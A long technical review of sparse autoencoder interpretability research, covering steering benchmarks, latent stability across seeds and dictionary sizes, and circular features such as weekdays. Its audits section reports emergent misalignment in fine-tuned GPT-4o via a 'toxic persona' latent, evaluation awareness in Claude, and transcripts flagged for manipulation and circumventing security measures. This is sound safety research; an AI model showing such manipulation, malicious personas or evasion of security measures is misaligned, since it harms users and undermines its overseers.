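| SAE, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, original result | 0.602 | 0.580 |
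| Prompting, original result | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Selection brings SAEs close to LoRA, and the paper reports a nearly threefold improvement over the original result. But the rerun scored higher than the original even before selection, which accounts for three quarters of the total gain at layer 31 and a little under a third at layer 20. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain the difference between the two runs.

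Selection also removes some concepts, while the LoRA and prompting scores still cover all of them. The remaining concepts may be easier to put into an answer, in which case every method would do better on them. There is some reason to suspect this, because prompting also improved when Jørgensen and Hansen changed the set of concepts.

### Better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen tried to correct the labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents that fire often in posts with a given tag and rarely in others. After removing rare tags and latents with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag from each forum. They then clamped each latent in Gemma-2-9B at a range of strengths and scored the answers as in AxBench.

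On several forums, these latents steered about as well as the LoRA result from AxBench, but worse than prompting. They nearly matched prompting on the score for including the concept. As a control, 100 random latents with their usual Neuronpedia labels did about as badly as in the original benchmark.

Dropping the output score from the selection reduced performance only modestly, even though the remaining criteria were based just on the text on which latents fire. For the selected latents, a label based on firing also describes what the decoder row does, as the single-concept interpretation predicts. But these latents were hand-picked, since each SAE has about 131,000 latents and each forum supplied 50 pairs. The result shows that good matches between column and row exist, but not how common they are.

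The contrast with AxBench, where choosing latents by detection didn't help, is harder to explain. The studies differ in their SAEs, concepts, selection rules and steering strengths. Jørgensen and Hansen chose their topics from tags that appeared on at least 50 posts, and they think common topics may be more likely to have their own latent.

### One row, many effects

Removing a latent always moves the activation vector along the same line, but the later layers can turn that movement into different outputs. Hoang and colleagues measured how much the outputs differ, using three SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 latents. They removed a latent in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the score of every possible next token changed. To isolate the latent's effect, they compared the SAE's reconstruction with and without it.

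Some latents were chosen for removal because they fired on nearly all examples of a task that depends on the prompt, such as copying a word that followed an earlier pattern. In one task, where the prompt assigns labels to sets of trigger words, removing nine such latents from the TopK SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine others that fired about as often and as strongly left it at 93.6% on average. The difference was much smaller for the ReLU SAE on the copying task, where accuracy was 95.7% after removing the chosen latents and 98.3% after removing the others.

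But only 3 of 239 such selections changed the next-token scores in a consistent direction. The researchers expected something like this, because a latent that helps to copy a word should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

For facts, they used latents that RAVEL's mask selects to change the country a city belongs to. These latents showed more structure, as you might expect of a latent for "France". Depending on the SAE, 14% to 36% of those with enough data had effects confined to a few directions. But only 25 of 10,632 had a single consistent direction.

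I think this result is weaker evidence against the single-concept interpretation than it might seem, because removing a latent for France should affect "Paris" after a question about capitals and "French" after one about languages. It isn't evidence for the interpretation either, since a meaningless latent could also have scattered effects. The result does undermine summarising a latent's effect with one list of promoted tokens.

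To change a city's country, the mask selected 12,900 latents in the ReLU SAE, about a fifth of the dictionary, and 2,828 in the TopK SAE. A successful edit, including one made with Korznikov and colleagues' partly random SAEs, therefore shows that a large group of latents carries the information, not that each latent in it stands for a concept.

### Combining neighbouring latents

If several latents share a concept, steering with just one should leave out part of it. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) looked at methods that rank latents by how differently they fire on desired and undesired outputs, then steer with the top hundred or more. They kept the top 50 latents and replaced the next 50 with 50 drawn at random from ranks 51 to 150. Some of the resulting sets steered better than the original top 100.

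Their own method starts with high-ranked latents and adds others with similar decoder rows, giving less weight to the less similar ones. This raised the average success rate in every combination of model, task and ranking method they report, but usually by only a percentage point or two. The largest gain was in making Llama-2-7B less toxic, where the rate rose from 80.8% to 85.3%. With the same ranking method on Gemma-2-2B, it rose from 73.77% to 73.79%.

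So neighbouring rows seem to carry part of the same concept, as you'd expect if the SAE had divided it among several narrower latents. The gains are probably small because the ranking already included most of what was useful, or because the neighbours also add unwanted material.

In their comparison, the lesson about probes also depends on the model. On Gemma-2-2B, steering with a probe direction hardly changed how the model handled conflicts between its knowledge and the prompt. The success rate was 42.4%, compared with 41.1% without steering and 60.3% with a difference in means. On Llama-2-7B, the probe did slightly better than the difference in means on all three tasks.

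### What successful steering leaves open

Suppose the later layers respond to a direction u, and a decoder row is 0.6·u + 0.8·v, where v is perpendicular to u and has little effect on the output. If adding 10·u produces the concept, then adding the row at a strength of 16.7 produces it about as well, because this also adds about 10 along u. It adds 13.3 along v too, but that changes the output little. Researchers usually tune the strength for each latent or concept, so they would compensate for the angle between the row and u without noticing it.

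To show that a row is the right direction, you'd have to compare it with nearby directions, each at the strength that produces the same amount of the concept, and see which does the least damage to everything else. AxBench comes closest, since it compares several directions for the same label in the same layer. Both ReFT-r1 and the difference in means did better than the decoder row, so either the label was wrong or a better direction for it existed.

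Steering also can't confirm that the latent *detects* the concept it produces, since adding a decoder row doesn't involve the encoder column. It doesn't rule out a mixture of concepts either. The synthetic latent that was mostly music and partly opera would presumably steer a model towards music, and a judge asked only about music would give it the highest score.

Steering doesn't show whether the network ordinarily computes with the direction. A large enough push along almost any direction will change the output somehow, and researchers have long changed models' behaviour by editing a few neurons as well. Ablation is better evidence because it removes something that was present, at the strength it had in real text. But it needs controls that match firing strength, which Hoang and colleagues used and Liu and Deng did not.

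A weak ablation effect is ambiguous too. The network may not use the direction, or other latents may supply enough of the same information to make up for the loss.

### Audits of GPT-4o and Claude

AI developers have used latents to investigate their own models. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) give the most detailed account in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad output, such as insecure code or wrong advice about cars, makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

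They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o before its post-training and ran it on the model before and after the harmful fine-tuning. They then proceeded in steps:

1. They ranked latents by how much their average activation rose on 44 test prompts, and kept 1,000 of them.
2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each one and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment. For each latent they limited the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.
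3. They steered the misaligned models in the opposite direction.
4. They read the texts on which the ten latents fire most strongly.

The ten latents were chosen out of 1,000 for their effect, so they were bound to look impressive in step 2. Steering in the opposite direction is a better test, and it did suppress misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The texts that activate the latents are separate evidence. The latent with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent, fires on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that ask a chatbot to play a character without limits.

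That latent's label, which is based on when it fires, fits its effect on behaviour well, but this isn't true of others on the list. Two of the ten are labelled "misc. fiction/narration" and "first person narrative". A reader wouldn't expect latents with those labels to make a model malicious, so someone searching the labels for dangerous latents would have missed both.

Wang and colleagues also broke misalignment down into kinds of behaviour. Steering with the toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a latent for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors. None of the fine-tuned models had a pattern of behaviour that matched any one latent, so misalignment, at least, isn't a concept that a single decoder row stands for.

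The toxic persona latent did well as a warning sign. Its change in activation separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, before the behavioural test detected any misalignment. But the latent was not very active when fine-tuning on human-written data made GPT-4o both incoherent and somewhat misaligned. Wang and colleagues think this is a different phenomenon, in which case low activation rules out only one kind of problem. They also note that their audit was easy because they already knew which behaviour to look for, could grade it automatically and were comparing models before and after a brief fine-tuning.

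Later work on four open models supports the main result. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that steering with single latents made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. When they searched a million web documents for the source of these latents, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

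Anthropic has used SAE latents to assess models before release. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes the 2025 assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. During post-training, the model became more aware that it was being evaluated, and latents related to evaluations fired more often. Anthropic's researchers then steered the model along those latents. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists SAE latents and other interpretability methods among the "practical tools" of its alignment assessment.

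For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic searched training transcripts at scale. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the system card, reports that an automated system flagged transcripts in which chosen latents reached the 99th percentile of their activation. The flagged transcripts included episodes of manipulation and of getting around security measures. In this use, a latent only has to point to transcripts worth reading, because people can then check the behaviour directly. A wrong label wastes their time but needn't lead them to a wrong conclusion. The high cutoff also avoids weak activations, where labels fit worst.

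Steering results from the same assessment may be harder to interpret. *Split Personality*, a blog post about the card, reports that steering with latents for transgressive behaviour encouraged that behaviour at low strengths and inhibited it at high ones. According to the post, weak steering introduces the idea, while strong steering triggers the model's defences. If that is right, a latent could stand for the same concept at every strength, but an auditor who tested only one strength could still be wrong about whether it encourages or inhibits the behaviour.

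## Retraining with other seeds and dictionary sizes

If latents are the network's own units, training another SAE should produce them again. A latent that never reappears might result from the SAE's random starting weights, in which case its label would describe an accident of training. Researchers have looked for the same latents in another network, in an SAE trained on the same network from another random seed, and in SAEs with larger or smaller dictionaries.

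### Another network

Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer model on the same text with a different seed, then trained an SAE of the same size on that model. They compared the two SAEs by when their latents fire, because the two networks use their neurons differently and comparing decoder rows directly would be meaningless. For each latent in the original SAE, they found the latent in the new one whose activity correlated best with it over 41 million tokens.

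The Arabic-script latent's best match had a correlation of 0.91 with it and was slightly cleaner than the original when weakly active. The median correlation across all latents was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This comparison somewhat favors the latents, because each had 4,096 candidate matches and each neuron had only 512.

The matched latents were less similar in which tokens they promote. For the Arabic pair, the token scores had a correlation of only 0.23. Another pair fires on "pone", an abbreviation of the journal name PLOS ONE. Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, yet their token scores correlate negatively. Both latents strongly promote the full stop that comes next in citations, but their scores differ for tokens that were unlikely to appear there. When Bricken and colleagues counted only a latent's effect on the tokens that actually came next, latents that fired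 together also tended to have similar effects.

So these latents aren't accidents of one training run. But both networks were trained on the same text, and that alone could explain why the latents recur. A latent for the word "nature" would presumably appear in any network that processes English text, including one with shuffled weights.

### Another seed

Researchers can directly compare the vectors of SAEs trained on the same network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed.

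Latents come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs latents one-to-one across the two SAEs to maximize their average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder columns and once on the decoder rows. They counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

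Some of the unshared latents may be rough copies of the same feature. If two decoder rows each have a cosine of 0.8 with the true direction and their errors are unrelated, their cosine with each other is 0.64, which is below the cutoff.

Alternatively, the network may have more features than the SAE has latents, and each run finds a different selection. In the simplest version of this idea, every run draws its latents at random from one pool. If any two runs shared 42% of their latents, about 1.3% (0.58⁸) of the latents in one run would be missing from all eight others. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs, for a total of nine, and about 35% of latents appeared in only one. Some latents must therefore be far more likely to recur than others.

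In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on a middle layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder row with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's row. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other runs, but few latents were close to that average. Just over half recurred in at least 95% of the runs, and about a tenth recurred in at most 5%.

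They repeated the measurement for other SAE designs, all with 16,384 latents:

| Design | L0 | Explained variance | Latents in at least 95% of other runs | Latents in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

ReLU SAEs were the most stable, even compared with a TopK SAE of about the same explained variance. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap for ReLU than for TopK. Overlap fell when they used more latents or let more of them fire at once, and it rose with longer training. But longer training doesn't seem to make all latents recur. In Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the share that almost never recur levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

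### What the unstable latents are

Many unshared latents have good descriptions. Paulo and Belrose found one that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on the detection test. The latent paired with it in the other SAE fired on short strings inside longer words, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.10. Anyone who trained only the other SAE would have missed the country-name latent. On average, though, latents that recurred in more runs had better descriptions.

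The unstable latents also matter less to the network. Gerasimov and colleagues removed a random set of stable latents, then four times as many unstable ones. Stable latents fire about two and a half times as often as unstable ones, so the removed unstable latents accounted for more firings in total. Removing them still did much less damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. Descriptions of unstable latents were also more often about spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of descriptions of stable latents.

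Gerasimov and colleagues think many unstable latents are different ways of dividing up the same part of the space. In a synthetic test, they gave 80 features generic directions in 32 dimensions and placed another 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. Latents for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs found the plane. Many different sets of directions describe a crowded plane about equally well, and the seed determines which set the SAE learns. A concept that the network represents along a curve could also produce unstable latents for this reason.

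In GPT-2, the unstable decoder rows from one run lie close to the subspace spanned by the unstable rows from another. But that subspace effectively covers about 60% of the dimensions, so the agreement is loose.

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of latents that recurred across seeds fell sharply, but many latents still had descriptions with high automated scores. Recurrence across seeds is therefore better evidence than a good description that a latent reflects something the network learned.

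Finding the same latent with other seeds still doesn't prove that it stands for a single concept. The synthetic latent mixed music and opera because the mixture lowered the training loss, so every seed should produce the same mixture.

### Should consistency be a goal?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should measure consistency routinely and design SAEs to achieve it. If the same latents recur from one SAE to the next, researchers can reuse labels and reproduce each other's findings about particular latents. Song and colleagues accept that exploratory work doesn't need this consistency, but they argue that it is necessary for claims about causes or safety.

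Song and colleagues measured consistency as the average absolute cosine between matched decoder rows, which reached 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. That average isn't comparable to the 42% figure, which is the share of latents above a cutoff. Song and colleagues also chose the settings for each design that gave the highest consistency.

The average rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most common. Matched latents with higher cosines also had more similar descriptions. When a language model rated this similarity from 1 to 10, pairs with a cosine above 0.58, about five sixths of the total, averaged 8.3, while those below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

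Unlike the other two teams, Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than ReLU. Their ReLU SAE had many latents that rarely fired. These lowered its average consistency, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Dictionaries can differ between runs and still be accurate. In a synthetic test with 80 features and 160 latents, the average match between the true directions and the decoder rows was 0.95, but the average match between two runs was only 0.77. Because there were more latents than features, each SAE could represent the same feature in several acceptable ways. In a smaller test with equal numbers of latents and features, the match between runs of TopK SAEs reached 0.97.

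Dictionaries can be consistent across runs without being right. If researchers freeze the decoder rows at one fixed set of random values, every run will agree perfectly about directions that mean nothing. Anyone who trains for consistency will therefore need other tests to rule out meaningless agreement. Gerasimov and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it starts from ordinary training. They pooled decoder rows from several runs, kept those most likely to recur and briefly trained a new SAE from them. The new SAE was more stable than an ordinary TopK SAE and reconstructed activations about as well.

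Two SAEs can score nearly the same on the usual benchmarks with largely different latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. The SAEs trained on less data were already close to the reference on reconstruction and single-latent probing. But by Paulo and Belrose's rule, a BatchTopK SAE shared only 2% of its latents with the reference at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For a ReLU SAE, the shares were 28%, 41% and 47%.

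### A yellow shovel

Bolik and colleagues made small changes to the input instead of retraining the SAE. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so if each latent stands for one concept, the latents that fire on "shovel" should still fire on that word in "yellow shovel", along with some new ones. SAEs trained on synthetic data behaved this way if they had enough latents.

For language models, Bolik and colleagues put up to five compatible adjectives in front of each of 200 nouns and looked only at the latents active on the noun itself. Typically, 20% to 60% of the latents that fired on the bare noun stopped firing when adjectives were added, and the share grew with each adjective.

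Absorption could cause these losses if a latent for "yellow shovel" fired in place of the one for "shovel". But Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, showed much the same losses. Bolik and colleagues also think interference between overlapping directions is too small to explain all the losses. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had fired at an earlier layer, so the model may have already used some of the information.

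The count probably overstates the change, since it gives a barely active latent the same weight as a strongly active one. Some latents should also turn off when the text changes. For example, a latent for "the word straight after *a*" should fire on "shovel" in "a shovel" but not in "a yellow shovel". Still, it would be a mistake to read the active latents as a list of the concepts present, each independent of the rest.

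### Feature splitting

Changing the dictionary size changes the latents in a more orderly way. Bricken and colleagues' SAE with 512 latents had one latent for base64 strings. With 4,096 latents there were three, and with 16,384 there were many more. In this pattern, called feature splitting, several narrower latents replace a broad one.

Of the three base64 latents, one prefers letters and another prefers digits. This split makes sense given the tokenizer, which would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token. The token after a single digit is therefore almost never a digit, and the digit latent promotes digits much less. The third latent puzzled the researchers until they decoded the strings it fired on and found ordinary text. For example, it responds strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is six spaces in base64.

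Splitting can therefore reveal distinctions that nobody thought to look for. It also affects which words latents promote. A latent for "the" in mathematical text promotes words such as "denominator" and "theorem", while a narrower one for "the" in machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier". But one of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents for "the" in different contexts, and it is hard to believe that a one-layer network needs them all as separate units. The L1 penalty may favour them, because one latent for "the" in physics incurs a smaller penalty than a latent for "the" plus another for physics. Bricken and colleagues suspect, however, that the network does use some of these combinations, since they allow sharper predictions than adding two separate effects would.

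The latents don't form a neat family tree, either. Some latents in a larger dictionary combine parts of several from a smaller one.

### Small dictionaries are incomplete

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs of any size find canonical units, which they define as unique, complete and atomic (impossible to break into smaller units). The units looked quite unique when the number of latents was fixed. Between GPT-2 SAEs of the same size, 94% of decoder rows had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

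Stitching compares SAEs of different sizes by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent has added information that the smaller SAE lacked, and it is called novel. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and now counts it twice. The old latents that resemble the new one are then removed, so that the new one replaces them.

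A latent's cosine similarity to its closest match in the smaller SAE predicts fairly well whether adding it to that SAE will reduce the error. For GPT-2, latents whose closest match had a cosine below 0.7 tended to reduce it. In the step from 768 latents to 1,536, 657 latents (43% of the larger dictionary) were novel in this sense, and adding them all reduced the error by almost 10%. One of them fires on "make sure", and no latent in the smaller SAE has a cosine much above 0.3 with it. By adding the novel latents and then swapping in the rest, Leask and colleagues could move smoothly from each size to the next, up to 12,288 latents.

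So a small dictionary leaves out some concepts and merges others. The omissions don't undermine the single-concept interpretation of the latents it has, except where feature hedging has mixed parts of the missing concepts into them.

### Large dictionaries are not atomic

The latents that get swapped are more of a problem. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction. An SAE with six latents can have one for each colour and each shape, so two fire on a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, so only the "blue square" latent fires. The larger SAE is sparser, but none of its latents stands for a colour or a shape alone.

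To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder rows of the first. This meta-SAE approximates each of the 49,152 rows as a sum of about four directions from a list of 2,304. It split the row for "Einstein" into directions for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It split the row for the Android operating system into directions for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time when given descriptions of the latent's parts, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents.

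The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variation in the rows. That is far more than chance, since four directions chosen from 2,304 random ones in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would explain well under 10% of a typical row. But 45% of the variation is unexplained, and the unexplained part of the Einstein row might be what is specific to Einstein. A network could also have a separate Einstein feature and place it near "scientist" because the two call for similar predictions. The decomposition shows that the rows share parts, but not that the network builds Einstein out of them.

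In October 2026, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* gave a more optimistic account of dictionary size. It proved that if activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, an SAE with the right sparsity should approximately recover the most common directions, and a larger SAE should keep these and add rarer ones. A broad latent that splits into narrower ones at one dictionary size should reappear alongside them at a larger size.

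The blue-square shortcut works only if each colour and shape has a fixed strength. If the strengths of "blue" and "square" vary independently, their sums fill a plane, and a single "blue square" latent can cover only one line in it. The theorem assumes that strengths vary in this way, so the shortcut does not contradict it.

The paper's experiments on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, support its predictions. About 70% of the latents in 4,096-latent SAEs had matches in every larger size up to 131,072. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their latents. For word prefixes, places and species, some broad latents did disappear at medium sizes and come back at larger ones.

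This is the best evidence so far that some latents don't depend on the choice of dictionary. But 70% of 4,096 latents is about 2,900, which is only 2% of the biggest dictionary. Embedding models may also have cleaner features than the middle layers of a language model, so the result may not hold there.

### The giraffe

Even a latent that recurs in every run and at every dictionary size might not be one of the network's own units. For example, a network that draws animals on request might have early layers that turn the request into fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and later layers that draw whatever the numbers describe. These later layers would have no part specific to giraffes. They would also draw a unicorn if given its numbers, even if the training data contained no unicorns.

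An SAE trained on those later layers would need fifty active latents per drawing if it had one latent for each attribute, because every drawing has all fifty. A single "giraffe" latent can reconstruct the whole set. If the attributes have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1, this reduces the L1 penalty from 50 to about 7. The SAE may therefore learn latents for "giraffe", "elephant" and so on, and a larger SAE may learn one for "fat giraffe".

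The network doesn't compute with "giraffe" or "fat giraffe", yet the "giraffe" latent would do well on nearly every test so far. It fires only on giraffes, and adding its decoder row to the activations makes the drawing more like a giraffe. Autoencoders trained with other seeds would probably learn it too, because giraffes are common in the data.

Unlike this network, a language model does thousands of different things, only a few of them at once. An SAE for it has to divide its latents among all of them and may not have a thousand available for animals. It might then do better with fifty attribute latents that fire together whenever the model describes an animal. That defence weakens as dictionaries grow, which fits Leask and colleagues' finding that larger dictionaries contain more combinations.

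Another reply is that there needn't be one correct dictionary size. "Animal", "giraffe" and "fat giraffe" can all correctly describe the same drawing, and each is useful for a different purpose. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a small dictionary can summarize a larger one, and that the "correct number of features" may not be well defined. Leask and colleagues advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. In their probing tests, the best size varied by dataset.

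This reply works for anyone who wants to know what is in the input, but not for someone who wants to know how the network makes its drawing, because "giraffe" would be a true label for the latent but the wrong variable for the calculation. To test this, you could change only the tail length in the activations and see whether the drawing changes in the same way for every animal.

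## Concepts that do not lie along one direction

Each attribute in the giraffe example had its own direction, but some concepts in real language models apparently don't. The day of the week, for example, has seven values that repeat in a cycle, while a single direction can only represent more or less of something. If a network represents such a concept with a plane or a curve, no single decoder row can stand for all of it, however good the SAE is.

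### Days and months in circles

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B to look for concepts that do not lie along one direction. They expected an SAE to cover a plane with many similar decoder rows, so they grouped rows with high cosine similarity. For each group, they reconstructed activation vectors using only that group's latents and examined their shape. In GPT-2, the reconstructions from one group formed a circle of the days of the week, in calendar order. Other groups gave similar circles for months and for years of the 20th century. In Mistral, they found circles for days and months.

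A plane may contain more than one feature. Latitude and longitude can each have their own direction if they vary independently, and breeds of dog can each have one because they don't occur together. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no choice of axes splits it in either of these ways. Real data meet this definition only by degree, so the researchers scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents on how closely they meet it. The three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. The researchers don't know why they found so few other interpretable examples.

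To test whether the models use the circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. They then fitted a plane to the activation vectors at the day or month token, moved the point on the circle to the position of another day or month, and set everything outside the plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector.

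A plane taken from the SAE's decoder rows worked nearly as well as the plane fitted to the prompts. At layer 8 of Mistral, it put the new answer's logit 2.0 ahead of the old one's, compared with 2.6 for the fitted plane. When the researchers reused both planes at layer 6, the SAE's plane still gave a lead of 2.3, while the fitted plane had no effect. The decoder rows evidently captured real structure in the model, but as a group rather than individually.

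GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing. Finding a circle in a network's activations therefore doesn't show that the network can calculate with it.

### What the circle is for

A model that answers well may not calculate by moving around the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February.

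They showed this by copying part of the activation vector from one prompt to another. Copying the sum from "6+8=" into a months question made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it normally answers months questions. Copying from "six months after August" into an addition prompt produced 14 (or, oddly, 114) in over 60% of cases and never a month. If the model had computed the month by moving around a circle of twelve, the copied part would have represented February instead of 14.

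This is consistent with the earlier interventions, which changed the day or month that went into the calculation. The circle can represent the input without doing the addition. Llama adds using other circles, which repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, so this still doesn't support the one-direction view.

It is also unclear whether the weekday circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues noticed that the days sit at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. But "very early on Monday" moved the activation vector towards Sunday and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented time continuously. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were at most about 6°, while neighbouring days are 44–60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next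 day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

Moving the activation steadily around the circle at layer 2 left the output nearly constant around each day and changed it quickly between days. Sentences that were ambiguous between two days had activations closer to the centre of the circle but still in line with one of the two days, rather than in the gaps between them.

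If the model has seven separate states for the days of the week, an SAE with one latent per day describes them well. "Monday" is a concept that a person can name and check, and seven decoder rows can reproduce seven points exactly. The rows would still have to share a plane, and only the angles between the rows would show the order of the days. The single-concept interpretation fits less well when concepts vary continuously. Gupta and colleagues suggest colour as a test case but haven't studied it.

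### Covering a circle with latents

Suppose a network represents hue as a point on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has n decoder rows spaced evenly around it. If only one latent fires, the nearest row is at most 180°/n away from the point. The best the latent can do is fire at the cosine of that angle, which leaves an error equal to its sine. The largest error is therefore

sin(180°/n)

Two neighbouring latents firing together can reproduce any point exactly, but their combined L1 cost can be as high as 1/cos(180°/n).

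| Decoder rows | Largest error, one latent | Explained variance, one latent | Largest L1 cost, two latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 81.8% | 1.41 |
| 12 | 0.26 | 97.7% | 1.04 |
| 32 | 0.10 | 99.7% | 1.005 |

With 12 decoder rows, each latent covers 30° of the hue circle, and a person might label one "orange". With 32 rows, each covers about 11°, and the label might become "reddish orange". Each latent looks monosemantic, and more so as the dictionary grows, but none stands for hue itself. Tiling the circle this way resembles the splitting of ordinary latents, except that a continuous curve has no natural stopping point.

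More dimensions make tiling much more expensive. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that if a feature fills part of a d-dimensional space and at most k of its latents may fire at once, with k less than d, the number of decoder rows must grow at least as fast as

(t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

where t is the length of the feature's vector and ε is the largest error allowed. With one active latent, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 10 times as many rows for a circle and 100 times as many for a sphere. If d latents can fire together, d perpendicular rows are enough (provided the latents can also fire negatively).

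An L1 penalty encourages tiling even then. Four rows at right angles can reproduce the whole circle, but the L1 penalty at a point halfway between two of them is 1.41. Adding a fifth row at that point reduces the penalty there to 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any new direction within the feature's space lowers the best achievable loss in this way, as long as the penalty isn't too large. The proof doesn't cover TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty.

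Latents that tile a curved feature could also leave too few for other features. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) treat training as allocating latents among features. An ordinary feature needs only one latent, but extra latents on a curved feature keep reducing the loss. If the curved feature is common enough, giving it another latent may reduce the loss more than using that latent for a rare feature. In one of their simulations with a single curved feature, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

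Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave like this. One possible reason for doubt is that the benefit of extra tiles shrinks quickly. In the table, going from 12 rows to 32 lowers the largest L1 penalty by only 3%. Michaud and colleagues also found that when the radius varied as well as the angle, their SAEs soon stopped benefiting from extra latents and didn't tile. The circles in GPT-2 vary in radius, so real features may be less prone to tiling than the simplest toy circle.

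### Curved concepts in Llama

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested how SAEs represent curved concepts in a real model. A concept manifold is a curved set of activation vectors along which a concept varies, such as the vectors for different temperatures, ages or colours. By their definition, an SAE captures a manifold if one group of latents reconstructs every point on it to within a set error. The group can have no more latents than the number of dimensions in the smallest flat space that contains the manifold, which is two for a circle.

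Researchers trained five kinds of SAE (ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and analysed only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained most of the remaining variance. The explained variance kept rising well after the group had as many latents as the manifold has dimensions, whereas it would have levelled off at that point if the SAE had captured the manifold.

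Several SAE latents also covered the same stretch of a manifold, and many fired together without forming a compact group. The researchers call this dilution. On the manifold for years, most SAEs had latents for the decade and latents for the last digit, each of which fired on one year in every ten. A person can name the concept "years ending in 7", but it picks out scattered points on the curve, so someone who looked only at that latent wouldn't learn that the model arranges years in order.

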